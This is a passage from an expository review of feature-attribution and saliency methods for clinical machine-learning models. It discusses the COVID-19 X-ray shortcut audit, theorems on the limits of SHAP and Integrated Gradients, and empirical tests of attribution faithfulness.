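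DeGrave and colleagues found that the network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. A network trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on images from the first collections. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive X-rays might show no sign of disease. This does not fully explain the gap, which remained when the team counted as positive only those X-rays on which a radiologist had noted possible COVID-19.

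To find out what the networks relied on, the team computed expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as the background set. On one negative X-ray, the map highlighted the lungs but also the laterality marker, a letter that identifies the left or right side of the body. On one positive X-ray, the strongest attributions were in the bottom corners, and on another the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Other maps highlighted arrows and notes on the images from the online collection. The style of the markers differed between the collections, and the corners and diaphragm probably reflected how technicians had positioned the patients.

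The team then edited X-rays and ran the network again. As a control, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size to each image. The probabilities below are converted from the log odds they report.

| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | About 1 in a million | 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
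| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

The new marker changed a confident negative prediction to one near 50%. The positive image remained clearly positive, so the marker wasn't the only feature that mattered. The map highlighted the shoulders only after the team had moved them, so the map of the unedited image did not show that their position mattered.

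The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The audited networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they relied on at least some of these changes, but only the separate edits show which ones had an effect.

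The fall in performance at other hospitals first exposed the problem, and the maps then suggested what to edit. Some of these differences were also visible in the average image of each collection, without any attribution method.

Maps may be more useful for finding shortcuts that also work at other hospitals, because testing there does not expose them. Networks trained by the same team could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more on outside images. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at several hospitals, a network can use it and still perform well in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is a rough estimate, because they did not remove all the shortcuts and measure the remaining performance.

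Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the published networks, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such networks was rare or nonexistent.

### One patient's map, sentence by sentence

Suppose the bladder cancer network gives a new patient's tumour a score of 0.80 for PD-L1, compared with an average of 0.45 for the background set. The attributions of the pixels at the margin sum to +0.30 and those of the interior to +0.05. A report might contain any of these sentences:

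| Sentence | Does the map support it? |
|---|---|
| "The network's score is 0.35 above the background average." | Yes, if the report states the background set. |
| "Expected gradients attributes 0.30 of this difference to the margin." | Yes, if the software took enough random draws. |
| "With an ordinary margin, the score would have been 0.50." | No. Pixels can interact, so someone must edit the image and run the network. |
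| "The network recognised abnormal tissue at the margin." | No. It may have responded to the outline. |
| "The PD-L1 is at the margin." | No. Each tumour in the training data had one label for the whole tumour. A pathologist would have to stain tissue from the margin. |
| "The tumour expresses PD-L1 because it is invading the bladder wall." | No. The network learned an association, which doesn't show what causes what. |
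| "A drug that blocks PD-L1 will help this patient." | No. Han and colleagues did not study responses to treatment. |

The attribution map supports only the sentences that compare the model's output with the background set. Anyone with access to the network can test the sentences about what it would do or what it responded to. The remaining sentences are about the patient, and no further analysis of the network can settle them.

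### Describing a model and explaining a disease

Carriero and colleagues make this distinction using a framework from the statistician Shmueli, which separates describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining causes. Developers train a clinical model to predict recorded outcomes, which it can do using associations alone. Attributions show the associations that the model uses, so they describe the model and, through it, the patients in the training data, but they don't explain what causes the disease.

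The argument also applies to models simple enough to read directly. In a regression with several predictors, the assumptions needed to interpret a coefficient as a causal effect usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment. If a trial assigned a drug at random, comparing a model's predictions with and without the drug may estimate the drug's effect. The randomisation doesn't justify interpreting the attribution for age in the same way.

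The COVID-19 audit supports the argument. The attributions to the markers correctly described a network that had learned to tell two collections of images apart. Nobody would conclude that the letter on an X-ray causes pneumonia, but it is much easier to mistake an attributed feature for a cause when it is a laboratory value or brain region, because it could be one.

The audit fits less well with another of Carriero and colleagues' conclusions, that attributions are a poor guide to whether a model makes medical sense. The highlighted markers and corners were implausible, and they did point to a real fault, because the association with the markers did not hold where doctors would use the model. In Carriero and colleagues' own simulation, the lower risk for older patients was just as implausible, but it was a real pattern among the hospital patients for whom the model was meant. An implausible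 attribution is therefore a reason to test whether the association holds where doctors will use the model, but not enough to reject the model.

Carriero and colleagues' description of attributions as good descriptive tools also needs more support for deep networks. The simulation used a tree-based model with only four predictors, and it is unclear whether the bladder cancer maps correctly describe even their own network. Carriero and colleagues also warn that such methods can hide interactions and add uncertainty about how the model works.

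The simulation also can't show how often attributions and causes differ in practice, since Carriero and colleagues chose its causal rules to produce differences. Even there, the large contribution of high blood pressure reflected a direct cause of the kidney disease, but a doctor looking at the chart could not have told which bars reflected causes. Attributions can still suggest hypotheses, such as a role for the tumour margin in PD-L1 expression, which researchers can then test on tissue.

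### From one fault to faults in general

One confirmed example is enough to prove that a network has a fault. The marker swap is such an example, and would be even if every other map in the audit were wrong.

Case reports can't show how reliably attribution maps reveal faults, because nobody has a reason to write a report about a shortcut that leaves no visible trace in the maps. Researchers can measure this reliability by deliberately planting shortcuts in many networks and comparing them with sound ones. They can then count how often the maps expose a planted shortcut and how often they suggest a fault in a sound network.

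Some shortcuts are also hard to see in any map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested, without attributions, whether classifiers each built to detect one shortcut could separate positive from negative X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate them in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Three other collections, curated by medical professionals, showed no such differences. These differences can affect the whole image, including the lungs, so if a network relied on them, its map might highlight the lungs and give a radiologist no reason to suspect a fault.

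## Theorems on what attributions can tell

A theorem can cover every network of a given kind, whereas tests with planted shortcuts cover only the networks that somebody has trained. The recent theorems about attributions mostly identify questions for which attributions are unreliable, even when computed without error.

Haufe and colleagues objected that SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) credit measurements that have no association with the disease. One reply was that an attribution describes the network, not the disease. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reply also has limits, with a theorem about whether attributions reveal how the network's output would change if one of the patient's values changed.

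### Opposite behaviour, same attribution

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG, expected gradients and marginal SHAP. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, linearity means that each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the function's value for the patient minus its average over the background.

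Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a higher value of some feature would raise the output, and answers by a fixed rule such as "yes if the bar is positive". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it says yes for a network whose output would rise. Its specificity is the probability that it says no for a network whose output would not. Bilodeau and colleagues take each figure for the network on which the rule does worst. A coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, whatever the network. For any rule based on the attributions, the theorem states that

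specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

This depends on two assumptions. Part of the background must lie outside the range of values the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside that range does not determine its behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

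An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the background be uniform between −1 and 1, the patient's value be x = 0.1, and the model be f(x) = x. The average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 0.1. Suppose we add a triangular bump of height 1 to the model between −0.9 and −0.5. The bump has an area of 0.2 and the background interval has a length of 2, so the average output rises to 0.1 and the SHAP value falls to 0. The model is unchanged near the patient, where its output still rises with x.

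The model −f, which has the bump inverted, also gets an attribution of 0, but its output falls as x rises. A model that outputs 0 everywhere gets the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must therefore treat f, −f and the zero model alike. If the rule returns yes with probability q, its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q, which gives the inequality in the theorem.

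Better software would not change this result, because completeness alone determines the attribution when there is only one feature. KernelSHAP and expected gradients would both give 0. Conditional SHAP would also give 0, although the general theorem covers only marginal SHAP.

### A potassium value with no bar

Both low and high potassium are dangerous. Suppose three networks predict the risk of death, and each adds nothing for a potassium between 3.5 and 5.0 millimoles per litre and 10 percentage points for each millimole per litre above 5.0. The patient's potassium is 5.2, which adds 2 points. The background set has 100 patients, 90 with normal potassium and 10 with a potassium of 2.5. The networks differ only in how they treat low potassium, as the table shows.

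| Points the network adds at a potassium of 2.5 | Background average | Patient's attribution for potassium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | −2 |

In all three networks, a rise in potassium from 5.2 to 6.2 would add 10 points to this patient's risk. A doctor who saw no bar might stop watching the potassium, and one who saw −2 might think a slightly high value was protective. IG with a single baseline has a similar problem. With a baseline of 4.2, potassium gets +2 in every network, but with a baseline of 2.5 it gets +2, −18 and −38 in the three networks.

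By the same reasoning, a network may respond strongly to a shortcut, such as a marker on an X-ray, even though the marker's attribution is zero. A feature can also have a large attribution when small changes to the patient's value would not affect the output. For example, if a model is flat except for the triangular bump, x = 0.1 has an attribution of −0.1.

### How often the sign misleads

The theorem guarantees only that any given rule fails on some networks. Trained networks might rarely behave like the ones in the proof. How often an attribution's sign gives the wrong direction depends on the kind of model and how typical the patient is.

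For curves of the form f(x) = ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and the same uniform background, the attribution and the slope often have opposite signs. They disagree for 17% of curves at x = 1, the edge of the background, 30% at x = 0.5, and 47% at x = 0.1, close to the background average. The slope term contributes little to the attribution for a patient near the average, so most of the attribution comes from the shape of the curve elsewhere. Small bars for nearly normal values may therefore be the least reliable guide to how changing those values would affect the prediction.

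These percentages are for randomly drawn curves, and the theorem gives no error rate for trained clinical networks. However, Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers had already seen interpretability methods fail many times in practice.

### What SHAP promises

Defenders of SHAP can object that its attributions are not meant to answer such questions. In the second potassium network, the attribution of zero is correct, because potassium adds as much to this patient's predicted risk as it adds on average in the background set. The prediction about a higher potassium was the doctor's own inference.

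*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends interpretation methods more broadly. In its author's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, and the article uses linear regression to show that SHAP values are not mysterious. In a linear model, a doctor who knows that the patient's value is above average can read the direction of the effect from the sign of the SHAP value. The theorem does not contradict this, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and so fails the second assumption. A deep network's slope can vary, and the chart does not show whether the network is nearly linear around a particular patient.

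The objection is right about what SHAP computes, but it doesn't answer the criticism of how people use it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the game-theoretic formulation does not match its proposed uses. A clinical paper goes beyond SHAP's comparison with the background when it calls a feature with a positive bar a "driver" of risk or suggests lowering that feature.

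### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question and then run the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For the potassium question, three runs at 5.2, 5.7 and 6.2 are enough to begin with, and would show increases of 5 and 10 points in all three networks. Raising and lowering each of 30 laboratory values once takes 61 runs, including one for the unaltered record. KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets and 100 background patients takes about 100,000 runs. Anyone who can use KernelSHAP can also query the network directly, because both methods need only its outputs. DeGrave and colleagues queried their network this way when they swapped the markers on X-rays and ran it again.

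Direct queries require many more model runs when the question is vague. If each of 30 values may go up, go down or stay the same, there are about 200 trillion combinations to try. The altered record may also be unrealistic, since a patient's potassium seldom changes while everything else stays the same. The answer also describes only how the network behaves, not how treatment would affect the patient.

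The plain gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem does not cover it. It gives the correct direction for a very small change, but does not guarantee anything about a change of any particular size. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree.

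The gradient can help predict the effect of changing an input if the model is assumed to be smooth. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of input, the output after a change of h differs from the straight-line prediction by at most Kh²/2. With a gradient of 10 points per millimole and K = 4, raising potassium by 1 millimole would add between 8 and 12 points. Without a bound on K, the change in output could be any size. Querying the model directly requires a similar assumption, because running it at three potassium values cannot rule out a narrow spike between them.

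### A feature that matters gets zero

Other counterexamples use yes-or-no features, so readers can check every possible input. Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk of death from whether the patient is on a ventilator and whether their breathing rate is normal or fast. The ventilator sets the breathing rate, so the network ignores the rate for ventilated patients and predicts a 20% risk for all of them. For patients not on a ventilator, it predicts 10% if the rate is normal and 50% if it is fast. All four combinations are equally common in the background data, so the average predicted risk is 25%.

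The patient is on a ventilator and has a normal breathing rate. If SHAP adds ventilator use first, the average prediction falls from 25% to 20%, and adding the breathing rate then changes nothing. If it adds the breathing rate first, the average prediction falls to 15%, and adding ventilator use then raises it to 20%. Averaged over the two orders, ventilator use gets 0 and the breathing rate gets −5 percentage points.

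For this patient, the predicted risk would be 20% at either breathing rate, and changing the ventilator entry would halve it to 10%. Yet the chart shows a bar for the breathing rate and none for the ventilator entry.

Researchers who study such cases use a definition from logic, in which a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to none of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction. Here the ventilator alone guarantees the 20%, so the breathing rate is irrelevant. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) report arbitrarily many counterexamples among classifiers that output only yes or no. This answers the possible objection that the early counterexamples were artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. The failures also persist in models whose output can change only at a limited rate.

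*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, a second paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, discusses alternatives based on these guaranteeing sets. One could, for example, keep Shapley's formula but let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The ventilator would then get 1 and the breathing rate 0.

This repair suits rules better than deep networks. Almost any change to a laboratory value slightly alters a network's output, so nearly every feature would count as relevant unless someone decided how large a change to ignore. SHAP's attribution for the ventilated patient is also defensible as an average, because a normal breathing rate does go with a lower predicted risk across all patients in the background, but it poorly describes what this patient's prediction depends on.

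### Why exact values are hard to compute

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, but that alone does not prove that exact Shapley values are hard to compute. A method might avoid going through all the subsets, as one does for tree-based models. A short argument shows that there is probably no such method for neural networks in general.

For any logical formula about yes-or-no findings, a ReLU network can output 1 if the formula is true and one extra finding is present, and 0 otherwise. The number of units it needs is roughly proportional to the length of the formula. If the patient has every finding and the baseline has none, switching on the extra finding adds 1 to the output when the findings already on make the formula true, and 0 otherwise. The extra finding's Shapley value is therefore above zero exactly when some combination of findings makes the formula true.

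Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values in every ReLU network would also solve this problem quickly, and therefore every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The clinical consequences are modest because the argument concerns exact values in the worst case. If a network outputs a probability, each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. Averaging over 10,000 random orders therefore gives a standard error of at most 1 percentage point per feature, regardless of the number of features, which is acceptable in clinical use. The examples from Bilodeau and colleagues and the example of the ventilated patient are more troubling because their attributions contain no computational error.

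### Ranking measurements that overlap

A different theorem concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by global importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many patients. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
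- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is total if it decides every pair, with no ties.

Their own word for the last property is "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions that add up. (The paper also describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP and IG have both.)

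To prove this, suppose one network relies more on haemoglobin and an equally good retrained network relies more on haematocrit. A total ranking must place one above the other, say haemoglobin above haematocrit. A stable ranking must then keep that order for the second network. But a ranking faithful to the second network would place haematocrit above haemoglobin, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and total.

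The conclusion nearly follows from the definitions, because a ranking cannot both match each model and stay the same across models that order the features differently. Correlation explains only why two such networks are likely to exist, and the proof does not use it. If two measurements are interchangeable, swapping them in a model gives another model that is just as good, so training should produce each order half the time.

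However, correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The largest perimeter and the largest area, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped order of importance in 48% of comparisons between models. Average area and a measure of how indented the nuclei were had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking.

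To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

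They call 68% a conservative figure because 20 models will miss many borderline pairs. But a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, which raises the figure. By their own calculation, a pair that only 5% of models would rank against the majority still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. With ten such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one crosses it would be 54%. The survey therefore shows that most datasets contain some pair whose order is doubtful, but it provides much less evidence about how much of a typical ranking is unreliable. Six of nine datasets in a "healthcare-related" group were unstable, but the group includes one on software defects.

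### Neural networks and single patients

On the breast tumour data, neural networks gave less stable feature rankings than tree-based models. Caraker and colleagues found that 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87%) were unstable across 20 networks, compared with 162 (37%) for the tree-based models. To check whether KernelSHAP's sampling was responsible, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. Only 47 pairs were unstable with samples of 50 patients, and 18 with samples of 200.

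Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks. Their random starting weights may not be the cause, because each network also had its own split of patients into training and test sets. When the researchers held the data fixed for the tree-based models, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, but they report no such check for the networks. These were ordinary networks for tabular data. For deep ECG networks, *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of models trained from different random starts.

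The theorem's proof also applies to a single patient's chart. If two equally good networks rank two bars in opposite orders for the same patient, no single ranking of those bars can be faithful to both networks. The proof does not show how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single patients are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over patients removes noise.

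That argument does not account for the size of the gap between the bars. Suppose lactate gets 10 points and age 0 for half the patients, and the reverse for the other half. The global averages are both 5, so a slight difference between two trained networks can reverse the global order. But it would not change the order in any patient's chart, because the gap there is 10 points. For two measurements as closely matched as perimeter and area, the bars are more likely to be similar in each patient, in which case the order could well change from one network to the next.

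The closest evidence on single cases comes from a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 tree-based models produced the explanation. The main reason given for a patient's high predicted risk could also change when a hospital retrains its network, but the simulation doesn't show how likely that is.

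### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training the model many times, averaging the sizes of the SHAP values across all versions, and reporting a tie when two features remain too close to separate. In simulated data with correlated features, using 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs of features swapped ranks from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Perimeter and area in the tumour data were harder to separate. With averages over 25 models, they still swapped ranks 30% of the time. With averages over 50 they never did, but this probably means little, because the researchers had only 50 models and so could compute only one such average. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

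Conditional SHAP can sometimes produce the tie without retraining, as it did for haemoglobin and haematocrit when they always moved together. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP remains vulnerable under ordinary correlation if the two measurements have equal effects and symmetrical causal positions. They acknowledge that their experiment does not test this properly, because it used the SHAP software's interventional setting rather than conditional SHAP.

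Averaging attributions across retrained networks suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements tend to predict death in a population. A doctor with one patient usually works with one deployed network. If that network relies on haematocrit but most retrained versions rely on haemoglobin, the averaged chart will put haemoglobin first. A faulty haematocrit reading could then change the patient's predicted risk with nothing in the chart to alert the doctor.

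## Tests of whether attributions match what the network uses

Theorems prove that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do so for networks trained on real patients' data. Measuring this directly would require knowing what each network's output depends on, and nobody can work that out by reading millions of weights. If a saliency map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the map may be wrong, or the network may really use the corner. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the highlighted inputs, randomize the network's weights, plant a known signal in the data or change features inside the network, and then check whether the attributions fit the result.

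### Deleting the highlighted inputs

Suppose a network uses ten findings to give a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, and an attribution method ranks two of the findings highest. Two scores measure how far the prediction depends on that pair:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the researcher deletes the top-ranked findings and keeps the rest. If the probability falls to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.60. Higher is better.
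- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the researcher keeps only the top-ranked findings. If the probability falls to 80%, sufficiency is 0.10. Lower is better.

Both numbers mean little unless they are compared with those for random pairs of findings, because deleting any two findings may lower the output. If random pairs gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.55, the method's choice of findings would be little better than chance.

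Dad, He and Shen (2026), in *HiGATE*, applied both scores to a network that represents tissue under the microscope as a graph of cells and regions. They measured accuracy instead of probability and reported sufficiency as the accuracy that remains, so higher is better for both scores. Removing the 10% of nodes that Integrated Gradients (IG) ranked highest lowered accuracy by 0.59, compared with 0.18 for random nodes. Keeping only those nodes left an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.21 for random nodes. IG also did better than Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer and had a drop of 0.48 and a remaining accuracy of 0.52. The team's own method scored highest, but it includes an analysis of what happens when inputs change, which is similar to what the test measures, so the comparison partly favors it.

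A faithful attribution can score poorly on a deletion test. If either of two overlapping findings is enough for a 90% prediction, deleting one leaves the prediction at 90%, even though the network uses both.

A more serious objection is that the altered inputs are unlike any in the training data. One of the two networks in the haemoglobin example adds 10 to its output whenever haemoglobin is low and haematocrit is normal, a combination that no patient has. For a patient with low values of both, deleting haematocrit by setting it to normal raises the output from 1 to 11. This increase shows how the network behaves on an impossible record, but not how it produced its prediction for the patient. Deleting part of an image leaves a grey or black hole, and the output may fall because the training images had no such holes, rather than because evidence was removed.

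### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A benchmark for interpretability methods in deep neural networks* (2019). The researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network has been trained on images with these gaps, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained information. In their tests on photographs, deleting the pixels that IG ranked highest reduced the retrained networks' accuracy no more than deleting random pixels did.

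But the retrained network is not the one that the attributions explained. Suppose the original network used only haemoglobin, and a faithful method ranked it first. If haemoglobin is deleted, the retrained network can use haematocrit instead and be just as accurate, so the faithful method gets a bad score. ROAR therefore tests whether the deleted inputs contained information that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the data.

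The location of the removed pixels can also reveal the diagnosis. If a method highlights the upper half of every diseased lung and the lower half of every healthy one, a network retrained on images without those regions can distinguish the two groups by which half is missing.

*Signal or noise?* uses a deletion test without retraining, designed to limit both the unfamiliar inputs and the leak. The study compared 12 attribution methods on 90 networks trained on 871,273 ECGs, ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. The test replaces the 1% of samples that have the largest attributions with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little random noise, and repeats this until it has replaced 30% of the trace.

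All the networks began with an AUC above 0.95. It fell to about 0.50, or chance, when SmoothGrad was used to choose the samples, and to about 0.65 with DeepLiftSHAP (the equivalent of Deep SHAP), the plain gradient, or the gradient multiplied by the input. These four methods lowered the AUC the most, and IG and GradientSHAP were not among them. With most of the other methods, the AUC ended near 0.75. Grad-CAM was worst, leaving the AUC at 0.92.

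How the gaps were filled may have influenced this ranking. Interpolation can almost restore the isolated samples that a speckled map selects, but it cannot restore a whole missing wave. This could put IG at a disadvantage to SmoothGrad, though it does not explain why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smoother still, did so badly. The main text also gives no result for randomly chosen samples, so it is unclear how much better than chance an AUC of 0.75 is. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* used Grad-CAM and IG, and reports that removing the top 20% of features lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random attribution. This is good evidence that the maps are better than random, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

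### Destroying the network's weights

An attribution map that reflects what a network uses should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Some methods produced almost the same map even with random weights. One was guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network.

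IG and the SHAP methods passed this test in *Signal or noise?*. The researchers randomised one network for atrial fibrillation, and the correlation between the old and new maps fell to nearly zero for all methods except guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad's maps do not depend fully on what the network has learned. But SmoothGrad had done best in the deletion test, which shows that its maps identified samples the networks needed, so a poor result under randomisation does not prove that a map is useless.

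*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) sets two reference points for judging how far the correlation between attribution maps should fall when part of a network is randomised. The ceiling is the correlation between maps from two halves of the same group of trained classifiers, which was 0.95 to 0.98. The floor is the correlation between maps of different animals with the same diagnosis. The study did not test IG or SHAP. For maps that combined gradients with internal activations, randomising the final classifier reduced the correlation with the original maps to between 0.03 and 0.19. For another method, LeGrad, the correlation stayed above 0.93 after the last block of the network was randomised, though the predicted class changed in a third to two thirds of the 12 images.

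Valerio and Ticona call passing the test a weak guarantee and note that other researchers have questioned whether it is enough. A program that used the weights only to generate random speckle would pass perfectly. In Valerio and Ticona's data, a simple classifier given each photograph as 16 coloured blocks recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, so much of the task could be done without seeing a lesion. The maps that passed could not show whether the networks relied on lesions or on how people had taken the photographs.

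Failing the randomisation test can also be misleading. After the last layer is randomised, the earlier layers still detect the same edges, so a faithful map of the altered network may resemble the original. The comparison itself can also create similarity. For example, if an X-ray is half black background and half tissue of even brightness, and the baseline is black, IG gives the background zero whatever the weights are, because the background matches the baseline. If the average gradients in the tissue are unrelated random numbers before and after randomisation, the correlation between the two maps is zero when the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions. It rises to about 0.47 when the researcher compares only their sizes, because both maps are blank in the same half.

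### Planted shortcuts in X-rays

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what the network will learn. They have the most control with simulated data, as in the DNA experiment that revealed a weakness of IG. Real medical images with a deliberately added shortcut are closer to clinical practice.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays and to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound only if it moved fewer than 10%.

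They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. Identical images have a similarity score of 1, and the researchers consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate.

| Network, tested on images containing the shortcut | Similarity of IG map to ideal map, hands | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the hospital tag | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Ignores the hospital tag | 0.46 | 0.41 |
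| Relies on the blurred background | 0.19 | 0.17 |

IG found the tag fairly well on hands but missed the blur. The middle row is more worrying for anyone who audits networks, because on knees the maps looked almost as much like evidence of a shortcut when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. The maps probably resemble the ideal map partly because both are mostly blank. If so, the first-row scores also overstate how well IG found the tag.

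These results apply to images that contain the shortcut. A map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag, so someone who doesn't suspect that tags matter may never check an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on ordinary images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the fault. The maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 for IG, but the maps of two sound networks can also differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests instead that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

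The 2022 study also asked two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds. Some saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only predictions. Among participants who received no warning about shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty network was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. A warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating. The only group to reject the faulty network, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a network's response to a concept the user names in advance.

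The participants did not see IG or SHAP attributions, and they judged dogs instead of patients. The result is still relevant to the COVID-19 audit, in which DeGrave and colleagues had seen performance collapse at other hospitals before they examined the maps.

### Known signals in unaltered brain scans

A tag pasted onto an image is much easier to see than most signs of disease. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) constructed the prediction targets instead of altering the images. Using brain scans from about 45,000 people, they trained networks to predict, for example, the volume of one small structure. Brain measurements are correlated, so a network could have guessed this volume from the rest of the brain. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the part of each measurement that other regions predicted. When they removed the target structure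 from the scans, the networks could no longer predict the adjusted measurement, which suggested that the signal came from that structure.

They also combined measurements from separate regions into artificial diseases, and trained a network to predict the total visible damage in the brain's white matter. For the damage prediction, each person's own lesions served as the correct answer.

SmoothGrad placed its attributions in the right regions most consistently. DeepLIFT also did well with the average scan as its baseline. Grad-CAM often missed the target. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards through the layers by fixed rules, highlighted unrelated regions. The main comparison included neither IG nor SHAP itself. On everyday photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse, so a ranking from photographs is a poor basis for choosing a method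 for brain scans.

Siegel and colleagues treat every attribution outside the target region as an error, which may be too strict. The adjusted volume measures how large a structure is relative to what the rest of the brain would predict. To estimate it well, a network might have to use the rest of the brain too, just as a model can use a suppressor variable to cancel noise. Removing the target structure would still destroy the prediction, because the other regions alone contain no information about the adjusted volume. The researchers discuss suppressors as a problem in real clinical data, but suppressors could also affect their own test.

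### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can also test an attribution by changing a feature and measuring the output. If the attribution gives that feature a large positive value, raising it should increase the output substantially. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews. The study involved no medical data.

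The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the language model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. A small classifier, called a probe, used these features to predict whether a review was favourable. The researchers used SHAP and IG to explain the probe's predictions. They then raised each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

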